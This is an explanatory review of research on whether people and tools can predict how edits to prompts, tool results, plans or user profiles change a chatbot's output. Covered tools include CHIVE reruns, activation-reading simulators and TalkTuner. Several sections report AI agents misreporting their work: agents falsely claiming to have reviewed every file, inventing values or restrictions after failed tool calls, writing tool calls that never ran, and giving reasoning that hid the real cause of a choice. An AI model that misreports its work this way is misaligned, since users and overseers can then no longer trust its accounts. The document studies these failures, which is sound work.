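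Lyu and colleagues tested a simple tool related to these, a planner for a household robot. A user says they have spilled a coke and asks the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model translates this into a goal, and the planner works out a sequence of actions, such as finding the coke, picking it up and putting it in the trash. The planner works within a predefined scenario, so it can't produce a plan if an edited goal mentions a recycling bin that the scenario lacks. The model did slightly better on this task without the planner, by 2.9 points, perhaps because there were only three kinds of action. But without the planner, nothing ensures that a change to the goal changes the plan.

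### Whether answers follow tool results

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when someone edits a structure that should determine the answer. In one of their four tasks, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false and adding up the points. If the researchers change a 2-point item from true to false, the grade should fall by 2 points. The structures in the other three tasks were sub-questions for checking a claim, a query for checking a statement against a table, and a step-by-step record of a Python function's variables.

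For each of 12 open-weight models, the researchers measured how often the answer matched the structure before the edit, and how often it matched both before and after. The second rate was lower by an average of about 18 to 24 points on three tasks and 7 points on the table task. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B on the Python functions, from 74% to 16%. The model still had the function and its input, so it could calculate the right output without the edited record. Doing so is a sensible way to deal with a wrong value, but it means that users can't control the answer by editing the record.

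The researchers then had eight models pass the edited structure to a tool, which calculated the result. In most combinations of model and task, the drop shrank to less than 3 points. On the fact-checking task, Qwen3-8B's drop was at most 3 points with the tool, but the exact improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the drop without it (41 points in the main results and 63 in the tool comparison). Some small models still had trouble even with the tool. Gemma 2 2B, for example, had a drop of 26 points on the chemistry task.

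This is good evidence that models usually copy an edited structure into a tool call correctly. But Somov and colleagues counted the tool's result as the answer, whereas in an ordinary chatbot the model still has to write the reply. They therefore didn't test whether a model would report the tool's result to a user.

*Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) tested this last stage with questions about chords, musical structure and key changes. When the tool's report contained the conclusion, models nearly always gave it as their answer, even when it was wrong. When the models had to derive the conclusion from the report, a single step of reasoning lowered their accuracy by up to 43 points. On the hardest questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15% when the answer was two steps away, below the 25% expected from guessing. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which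 reasons before it answers, scored 86%.

The effect of changing a tool's stated conclusion should therefore be easier to predict than the effect of changing one of the facts behind it. If the savings program prints the final balance, the model only has to repeat it. If it prints the interest for each year, the model has to add ten numbers to the original $5,000, and could make a mistake that the program didn't.

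Models can also fail to use a correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), which covers maths problems worked on with code, classes this as a separate error, "Tool Ignored". And an edit can lead to a call that returns nothing useful, for instance if the user changes an account number to one that doesn't exist.

Sethi and colleagues tested such cases by having every tool call fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up values such as bank balances and stock levels in invented company systems. In 14.1% of cases it gave a value that the result didn't support or blamed a made-up restriction, such as not being allowed to see account balances. It never did this when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, it did so 45.3% of the time if the value was blacked out and 8.1% of the time if the result was empty. These figures include replies that repeated a corrupted value as though it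 were the answer, so they don't measure invention alone.

Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had worked reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. A clear error message also helps someone predict the effect of an edit, because the model will almost always report the failure.

### Logs and the model's account of them

A chatbot's claim that it "checked all the files" is a self-explanation and may be false. A log comes from the software that ran the calls, so it can show whether the model opened each file.

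Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared the two in 1,140 runs. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if even one line found nowhere else appeared in the output of a tool. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had read. These are some of the results, as percentages of each model's runs:

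| Model | Read some of every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

About two-thirds of the reviews were incomplete, and 80% of those had misleading reports. The test was lenient because an agent could get credit for reading a long file after reading only one line. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

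These false claims can lead users to mispredict the effects of edits. If an agent says it reviewed a file, a user will expect that adding a serious bug to the file would change the report. But if the log shows that the agent never opened the file, its contents can't have affected the report. The user still can't be sure what would happen on a new run, because the agent might open the file this time, and the log usually doesn't record why the agent skipped it before.

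A log can also be incomplete or easy to misread. Many of the agents gave part of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on a subtask. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately. Without those records, they would have counted some files as unread that a subagent had read.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that a call can appear in a transcript without ever having run. Among runs it classes as "semantic-wrong", the share with invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. In these runs, the commercial models produced 469 transcripts with no executed call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the call, so any result in the answer came from the model rather than the tool. The software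 was partly at fault. Qwen2.5-14B made real calls in 61% of runs, but in 93.5% when it used a different interface. A reader should therefore look for the value the tool returned, not just the text of a call.

A log can accurately record a mistaken call. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one "hallucinated" call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs. The term seems to mean a call based on a false assumption about the environment, such as that a missing file exists, rather than a false report of a call, so the high figure isn't a reason to distrust logs. Such calls appeared in 32.3% of runs that solved the problem and 46.6% of those that failed.

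### People reading traces

A trace often contains the information needed to find a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence against the error, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the trace might do better but would have to find the evidence among many pages of routine steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this with 12 people each. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the actual one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

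The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. A user who knew this could have predicted that adding "we live in Seattle" might change the price, but only two participants noticed the assumption. They asked for resident prices, and the agent failed to carry out both requests. So even a user who finds the right thing to edit can't be sure that the agent will act on the edit.

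The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with it and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 without it. They also found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, though with so few people the difference in speed could be due to chance. As with the explanations of GPT-4's answers, clearer information increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

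Other displays have done better on narrower questions. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They answered 95% correctly with a visual display called VibeTrace and 76% with the coding tool's own logs. The questions covered only ten traces, with one question about each.

People also misjudge correct programs. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the mix of comments and code behind a correct answer was also correct. On questions about dates, the workers marked about 12% of these programs as wrong, but the researchers found that 42% of those were fine. Some workers had wrongly thought the code misused a Python library. Someone who misreads a library function this way would probably also mispredict the effect of changing its input.

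These studies measured error detection, understanding, time and confidence. *HANSEL* (2026) was also designed to measure how quickly and accurately 14 people could check web agents' answers, and what they thought of the display. None of the studies asked participants to predict the output after an edit to a program, a call or the original question. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to change a particular step and continue from there, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict the result.

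Researchers could use the savings example to run such a test. One group would see the answer and its program, and another would see only the answer and the model's explanation. Both groups would then predict the new answer after one edit that changes the rate and another that adds "simple interest". The program should help most with the rate change. Its effect on the simple-interest prediction is much harder to guess, because seeing the old formula could remind people that it has to change or lead them to keep using it.

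## Simulators and rerunning the edited input

Someone who wants to know what an edit will do can often make the edit, rerun the target model, and see how it responds. A simulator predicts the response without running the target model on the edited input. It could be another chatbot, a small model trained to imitate the target model, or a simple rule like the one about overtime. The language models used as predictors in earlier experiments were simulators.

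The most common way to answer a what-if question is to change an input and run the model again, for example to see how more exercise would affect someone's predicted risk of diabetes. This approach accounts for 49% of the what-if analyses classified in *PRAXA* (2025). In another 17%, the user chooses the result they want and the software searches for inputs that produce it.

A forecast adds very little if the user has one edit in mind and the chatbot is cheap to run, but it becomes useful when there are too many edits to try. A form with ten fields and four alternative values for each has 40 one-field edits and 720 two-field edits. Running each edited form 30 times would take 22,800 runs. A simulator could pick out the edits most worth testing.

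A rerun can also do harm. If an agent has just emailed a company's customers, rerunning it with a different instruction could send them a second email. A developer can rerun it in a test environment with fake customers, but the agent may behave differently there. Some people can't rerun the model at all, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's screening system or researchers studying a model that its provider has retired.

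### How CHIVE tests edits

CHIVE, the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues used to produce their training questions, is a systematic way of rerunning edited prompts. It has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
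3. **Investigate.** A Claude agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the same yes/no question to every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

(For the training data, the researchers used 10 responses per prompt to save money.)

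One investigation was the earlier example of Gemma 3 27B and the function with inputs named `max` and `min`. The function is called `randomNum`, and a user had asked Gemma to explain the animation script that contains it. It multiplies `max` by a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, rounding down gives 0 to 9, so the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then treated `max` as the upper limit and gave a range of 2 to 9.Renaming the parameters cut this error from 26 of 30 responses to 1, and the agent's other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

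| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| User asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

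Neither name causes many errors on its own, but together they suggest a range. `upper` and `lower` have a similar but weaker effect. Someone who read Gemma's correct working would have had little reason to expect renaming the parameters to matter.

The yes/no question counts a response as free of the error even if it doesn't give a range, so the 1 in 30 result doesn't show that Gemma gave the right range in the other 29 responses. This matters most for the request to find bugs, which could have led Gemma to write about something else.

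Reruns can also expose a wrong reason in a chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues ran the pipeline on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The model was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who trusted the reasoning would have predicted that the order made no difference.

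An investigation with 30 responses per prompt cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. This excludes the cost of the target model, which the researchers ran on their own servers. Most of the money went to finding a behaviour and working out its cause. A user who already knows which edit to test needs only 60 runs of the chatbot and a way to count the results.

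### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate $p_1$ with the original prompt and $p_2$ with the edited one, and a researcher runs each version *n* times. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 30 runs of each version and both rates near 50%, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.129$$

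or about 13 percentage points. If the edit had no effect, the measured rates would still differ by 15 points or more about a quarter of the time. They would differ by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. To get the 95% margin of error down to 15 points, the researcher would need about 85 runs of each version, and a margin of 5 points would take about 770.

With 30 runs, an edit that does nothing would therefore almost never reach the 50-point threshold that Karvonen and colleagues set for a real effect. Their 15-point limit for no effect is less reliable, because an edit with a true effect of 20 points would show a shift of 15 or less about a third of the time. So some edits in the "no effect" group probably have a modest effect. The training data is noisier because it uses only 10 runs of each version. The standard error near 50% is then 22 points, and an edit that does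 nothing would produce a 50-point shift about 4% of the time.

In the `randomNum` table, the error rate was 14 points lower with the explanatory comment, which could easily be noise. It was 44 points lower with the request to find bugs, a difference of about four standard errors, so the request almost certainly had an effect. The investigation lists this result as evidence against the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs in order to be helpful, because the error still occurred 43% of the time. That may be a fair judgment about the main cause, but a user who wants fewer errors still has good reason to ask Gemma to find bugs.

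The more edits someone tries, the more likely one will seem to work by luck, so the best one is worth rerunning with fresh samples. The researchers did something similar by having an agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the results replicated.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

More runs reduce random variation, but they don't show whether the meaning of an edit changed the answer or whether any rewording would have. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions and counted how often a model's answer changed. Paraphrasing the questions without changing their meaning changed the answers almost as often. Someone who tested only the gender swap might have concluded that the model treated men and women differently.

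The comparison needs a third version of the prompt, a harmless paraphrase. If changing "male" to "female" changes the answer in 20% of cases, the user should also check how often the paraphrase changes it. Only the excess over the paraphrase rate is evidence about gender. If the paraphrase rate is also 20%, the user has mostly learned that the model is sensitive to wording. Gender could still matter for some patients, but an average would hide this.

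Edits also often change several things at once. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes both the patient's gender and first name in its main test. It then tests each change separately, for instance by changing Keisha from female to male but keeping the name, or by only renaming her Aaliyah. The researchers also ran 500 cases twice at a temperature of 0, because even that setting doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

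### Forecasts from a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to test simulators. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some versions of the test, Opus could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations, with up to five calls for each edit. They tested these tools:

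- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what the target model was representing at a certain point.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label for the concept it seems to represent.

None of the tools improved the forecasts. The table shows results for 1,294 proposed edits with Gemma 3 27B as the target, including repeats with two other predictors. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

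| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The researchers tried to make the tools work by varying the number of calls and the amount of text the tools covered, and by having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts. They also repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the target, with its reasoning on and off, and with a larger set of edits that they hadn't filtered for quality. The tools didn't help in any of these tests.

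Their explanation is that the tools' outputs almost always mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not that one causes the other. They checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that had changed the behaviour, and found an explicit causal statement for only 3. Vaguer hints were common, but the predictor could mostly get the same information from the transcript.

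The descriptions did change the predictor's answers, often for the worse. In one example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of another tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly attributed the choice to his fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would leave the behaviour unchanged. With them, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

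The same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. The activations of those models contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. In the `randomNum` case, the cause appears in the prompt, and it is hard to tell that it affects the output.

The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them. Changing the activations that represent the parameter names and watching Gemma's answer would have been close to running the experiment itself. The study therefore did not test tools that intervene inside a model or study its weights. It is also unclear how well any read-only tool could do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without a rerun.

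Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that good forecasts on their test would have no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can just run the edited prompt. They intended the test as a check on tools that people also use for questions no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is evidence, though not proof, that it also fails on these.

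A simulator that sees only the transcript can still save many reruns. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible edits change a behaviour, and the simulator is as accurate as Opus was without the tools. It would flag about 37 of the 50 and about 247 of the other 950. Rerunning only the flagged edits would take about 284 tests instead of 1,000, but would miss about 13 edits that change the behaviour. This suits someone who needs any edit that fixes an error, but not someone checking that no edit makes a chatbot give dangerous advice.

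### Learning from the results of other edits

The results of a few reruns might also help a person predict the next one. Alipour, Ray and colleagues tested this in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), using a system that answers questions about images. In one example, the system's answer about which sport a photo showed changed from tennis to baseball when software removed the racket.

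Online workers saw an image, a question and the system's answer. They predicted whether the answer would change when the software removed a particular object. Before predicting, one group saw what happened when the software removed two other objects from the same image. This group scored 67.0%, compared with 61.3% for those who saw no examples. The score averages accuracy on changed and unchanged answers, so always guessing "no change" would get 50%.

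In a harder task, people predicted whether the system would correctly answer the same question about a different image:

| Examples shown first | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Two random images and questions | 62.3% |
| Two edits of the original image, chosen from where people look | 63.8% |
| Two edits of the original image, chosen from the system's attention | 60.0% |
| Two other real images with the same question | 64.9% |

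Random examples account for most of the improvement, although Alipour and colleagues conclude that controlled edits teach people more than random examples do. Edits based on where people look scored 1.5 points higher than random examples, a difference that could be due to chance, and edits based on the system's own attention did worse than random examples. People who saw the real images scored highest, mainly because they became better at recognizing when the system would be right, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes than people who had seen no examples.

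The edits based on where people look were more useful for spotting mistakes. People who saw them predicted 54.5% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 45.6% for people who saw no examples. This makes sense, because an answer that stays the same after the relevant object disappears is a clear warning that the system may be wrong.

The system in this study was far simpler than a chatbot and picked from a fixed list of about 3,000 answers. A single result from a chatbot could be a fluke, so showing people rates from repeated runs would probably be better.

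### Tools for comparing prompts

Several tools let people rerun edited prompts without writing code. ChainForge (Arawjo, 2023) displays responses from different prompts and models side by side. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, which removes or replaces phrases in a prompt, runs the model on each version and estimates how much each phrase influenced the answer. It tries to keep the edited sentences grammatical, so if it deletes "in" from "pain in the neck", it also deletes "the neck". Everyone in the user study completed the tasks and gave positive feedback, but the study focused on whether the tool was usable and useful, not on how well people could predict the effects of new edits.

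People find it hard to see what an edit has done, even when they can read the outputs. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 50 online participants two groups of ten short texts and asked how the groups differed. In one test, the texts described either Dr. Smith or Dr. Li, and the only systematic difference was the doctor's gender. Fewer than 60% of participants noticed it without help. In the other, the texts described a farm in either Kansas or Kenya, and the crops differed. Only 25% noticed this, while 54% reported differences that were random variation.

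Participants did better when the researchers showed them a set of words that differed between the groups, such as "corn" in one and "maize" and "beans" in the other. But this was easier than using the automated method, because the researchers had already chosen the right words. In a separate test, the doctors were male in 50% of the stories in one group and 80% in the other. The researchers' preferred method missed this difference with 10 texts per group and found it with 50. That is consistent with sampling error, since a 30-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors with 10 texts per group.

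The best way to display the outputs depends on what the user wants to know. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GROVE, which merges many responses into a single graph that shows shared wording once and branches where the responses differ. They compared the graph with a plain list of the same responses in three studies with online participants. People using the graph were 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets of responses was more varied. But when identifying specific differences between the outputs of two prompts, with 20 responses per prompt, people were 10 points more accurate with the list. A user checking what an edit did is usually looking for specific differences, so a list may work better for them.

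People also have to think of edits worth testing. *PatchLens* (2026) compared two tools that show non-experts how a language model works. One starts with a default sentence, and only 1 of its 29 users wrote a prompt from scratch. The other, PatchLens, shows nothing until the user enters a prompt, and 21 of its 32 users wrote at least one of their own. The tools differ in other ways, but an empty box may be a simple way to get people to try their own edits.

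## Plans, user profiles and internal states that users can edit

Some interfaces show users an intermediate object, such as the chatbot's plan for a reply or its profile of the user, and let them edit it. If changing "vegetarian" to "eats fish" in a profile reliably added fish to the chatbot's meal suggestions and changed nothing else, a user could predict the edit's effect from the label alone, without an explanation.

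### What an editable representation has to do

For a label to work as a prediction, three things have to be true of the object it describes:

1. Dependence: the output depends on the object. If the chatbot ignores the profile, editing it does nothing.
2. Matching effect: the edit does what its label suggests. If "eats fish" brings steak to the table, the chatbot is using the profile, but not in the way a reader would expect.
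3. Stability: unrelated behaviour stays the same. A menu that gains fish but loses its dessert fails here.

Researchers can test all three by rerunning the chatbot and comparing how often fish appears and whether the number of courses changes. They could change "likes jazz" to "likes opera" as the harmless edit for comparison.

The interest rate in the savings program passes easily, but plans and profiles written in ordinary language are less certain.

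### Plans made of text

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) splits a task into steps and gives each step to a separate run of the same model. One task is to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph. The first run lists the problems, such as too many words on the slides. The second suggests improvements for each problem, and the third writes the paragraph. The user can edit the lists between runs.

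The last run receives the lists of problems and suggestions but not the original feedback, so if the user deletes the complaint about wordy slides, the model has no other source for it. Editing the lists therefore controls the output more firmly than editing a chain of thought, which leaves the original question in place. The model can still invent a complaint, though, or soften a suggestion until it is effectively gone.

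Twenty people at a large software company used both this system and a plain text box connected to the same model. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box, and they rated the chain as more transparent. Two people who didn't know which system had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. Participants reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time with the text box and 36% of the time with the chain.

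Some of the improvement in quality may have come from the plan itself, since the researchers had already designed a suitable chain for each task. Wu and colleagues also concluded from participants' comments that the small steps helped people calibrate their expectations of the model. That is close to saying that people became better at predicting the model, but the study didn't score any predictions.

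*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets people edit a reasoning model's chain of thought. Its prototype, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to arrange DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of topics. For a question about where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beaches and another might contain a question about the user's budget. The user can answer such questions and edit, delete or add branches. Hippo then replaces the original reasoning with the revised text, and DeepSeek-R1 uses it to write a new answer.

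DeepSeek-R1 still has the question at that point, so it may give much the same answer whatever the user deleted. A sentence the user types may also be one the model would never have written, and in the blackmail tests such sentences barely changed the final decision. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how often editing a branch changed the answer.

Hippo also highlights the branches connected with each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o chooses these connections by judging whether a branch's text supports the sentence, without testing whether the sentence goes away when the branch is deleted. The paper describes the highlighting as a way to trace how reasoning steps influence conclusions, but a branch can match a sentence closely in meaning and still may have had little influence on it. In the sheep problem, likewise, readers picked a step that looked relevant but made no difference.

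Sixteen people used Hippo and a version that showed the reasoning as plain, editable text. They worked on dilemmas such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. The table gives average ratings out of seven.

| Rating | Plain editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
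| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 |

The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance, and the difference in confidence was barely statistically significant. People also edited less than the ratings for control might suggest, seldom changing the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question.

One participant told Hippo that a friend sometimes gaslights people, and the new answer included advice for when the friend does this. The edit had the expected effect, but typing the same detail into an ordinary message would probably have worked too, and the study did not compare the two. Another participant said they trusted the final answer to follow their feedback, which is a kind of prediction that the researchers could have checked.

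*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a version that needs no special software. A long prompt contains instructions for the model to number its reasoning steps, offer them for editing, recalculate only the steps that depend on an edit, and base its answer strictly on the latest version. Nothing outside the model enforces these rules, and the model determines which steps depend on which.

The paper has only one sample conversation, about treating minority dialects fairly, and no user study or measurements. When the user revises step 4, the model rewrites all five later steps. Some of the rewriting clearly follows from the edit, such as a new mention of correcting past labelling mistakes. But a model asked to write the same steps again would probably change some wording even without an edit, so the conversation doesn't show how much of the rewriting the edit caused.

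### A dashboard of what the chatbot assumes about the user

A chatbot can adapt to a user without writing anything down about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such assumptions in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured precision.) Their dashboard, TalkTuner, sits beside the chat window and shows the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage for confidence. It works in three stages:

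1. Read the attribute. After the user's message, the software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and takes the model's activations at the last word. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, turns them into a probability for each category.
2. Change the activations. When the user pins an attribute, for example to "male", the software adds a fixed vector to the activations in ten of the model's layers. It repeats this for every token of the reply.
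3. Regenerate the answer. The model answers the same message again with the altered activations.

If *x* is an activation, *v* is the vector for the pinned category and *N* is the strength, the model continues from

$$x' = x + Nv$$

Pinning an attribute such as "male" sets the display to 100% and pushes the model's activations in a direction that separated male users from others in the training data, rather than changing a stored value. The data came from language models playing the part of users, because the researchers had no suitable labelled real conversations.

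The researchers trained one set of probes to read attributes and another to control them. They tested control with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to its setting. The table gives the percentage correct. Guessing would score 50% on the control test.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
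|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the attribute, reading probes | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Reading the attribute, control probes | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Controlling the answer, reading probes | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Controlling the answer, control probes | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The probes that read attributes more accurately were less effective at controlling the answers. Over all 120 questions, they produced about 105 correctly matched pairs of answers, compared with 117 for the control probes. The gap is modest, but it shows that the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

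These results are good evidence of dependence and of a broadly matching effect, but not of stability, because GPT-4 only had to decide which answer suited which kind of user. In one example, the model had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available. GPT-4 could correctly match that answer to the poorer user even though the edit had made the model say something false. A user would more likely expect the same flights with the cheap ones first.

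### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people, most with backgrounds in science or technology, used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns, well below the accuracy on the synthetic conversations. Averaged over all turns, the display was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

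The researchers saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour. One man noticed that it listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. To predict the next answer, users need the dashboard to match the chatbot's behaviour, even if it describes them incorrectly.

People liked the dashboard, rating their desire to see the chatbot's profile of them at 6.11 out of 7 and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. Nearly half found answers they considered biased. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers with gender set to male. Another asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary with socioeconomic status set to low and got an eight-day trip.

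Participants found these effects by comparing one regenerated answer with another. Any change to the activations might alter the length of an itinerary, so the Maldives example would be more convincing if the researchers had also tried random changes of the same size. Pinning one attribute may also have changed others. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the model represents the four attributes independently.

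Newer methods don't need a fixed list of attributes, so they can detect assumptions about the user that a dashboard limited to age, gender, education and status would miss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English. The researchers had another model describe Claude's activations in words, and the descriptions suggested that Claude was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

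Asking the chatbot to describe the user may not reveal such assumptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Neither study let users edit the profile, so neither shows whether these richer descriptions would make better controls.

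### Whether users predicted an edit before making it

The user studies of AI Chains, Hippo and TalkTuner collected ratings, comments and records of what people did, but none asked participants to predict an edit's effect before making it. Participants reported feeling more in control, but that may not mean they could predict what their edits would do. In Hong and Roth's study, participants became much more confident after reading explanations, while their accuracy hardly changed.

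The limited evidence on prediction comes from cases where the effect of an edit surprised people. The dashboard's designers wrote that they hadn't expected the shorter trip to the Maldives, although they had built the control themselves. One participant said the fun of the dashboard was toggling the settings and seeing how the answers changed. That is a good way to explore, but it tests a user's understanding only if the user predicts the change first.

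GPT-4's high scores don't measure forecasting either, because it saw both answers and had to match them to two settings. After reading an answer that says there are no direct flights to Hawaii, it isn't hard to guess that it goes with the low-income setting. Someone who saw only the original answer would have to come up with the possibility of missing flights on their own.

Hippo's study came close to a suitable design, because participants saw both DeepSeek-R1's original answer and the revised one. The researchers could have shown the original first and asked participants to predict what the edits would change before showing them the revised answer. A second group could have made the same predictions from the plain text, which would have shown whether the tree improved people's predictions or only their ratings.

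### Editing a description of the model's internal state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural-language autoencoder, also turns text back into activations. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor *R* receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

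$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check a description of an activation because they don't know what the activation encodes. Instead, they count a description as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

This doesn't guarantee that the reconstructor uses the words in the same sense a person would. Training keeps the text readable by starting both parts on ordinary summaries and penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far, but it rewards only reconstruction. Descriptions also contain false details. If the text is about a royal dynasty, for example, the description may mention a king who doesn't appear in the text.

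To edit an activation, a researcher changes some words in its description and runs the reconstructor on both versions. The difference between the two rebuilt activations is the direction of the edit:

$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text})$$

The researcher scales this difference and adds it to the model's real activation. Adding the difference preserves any part of the original activation that the description left out.

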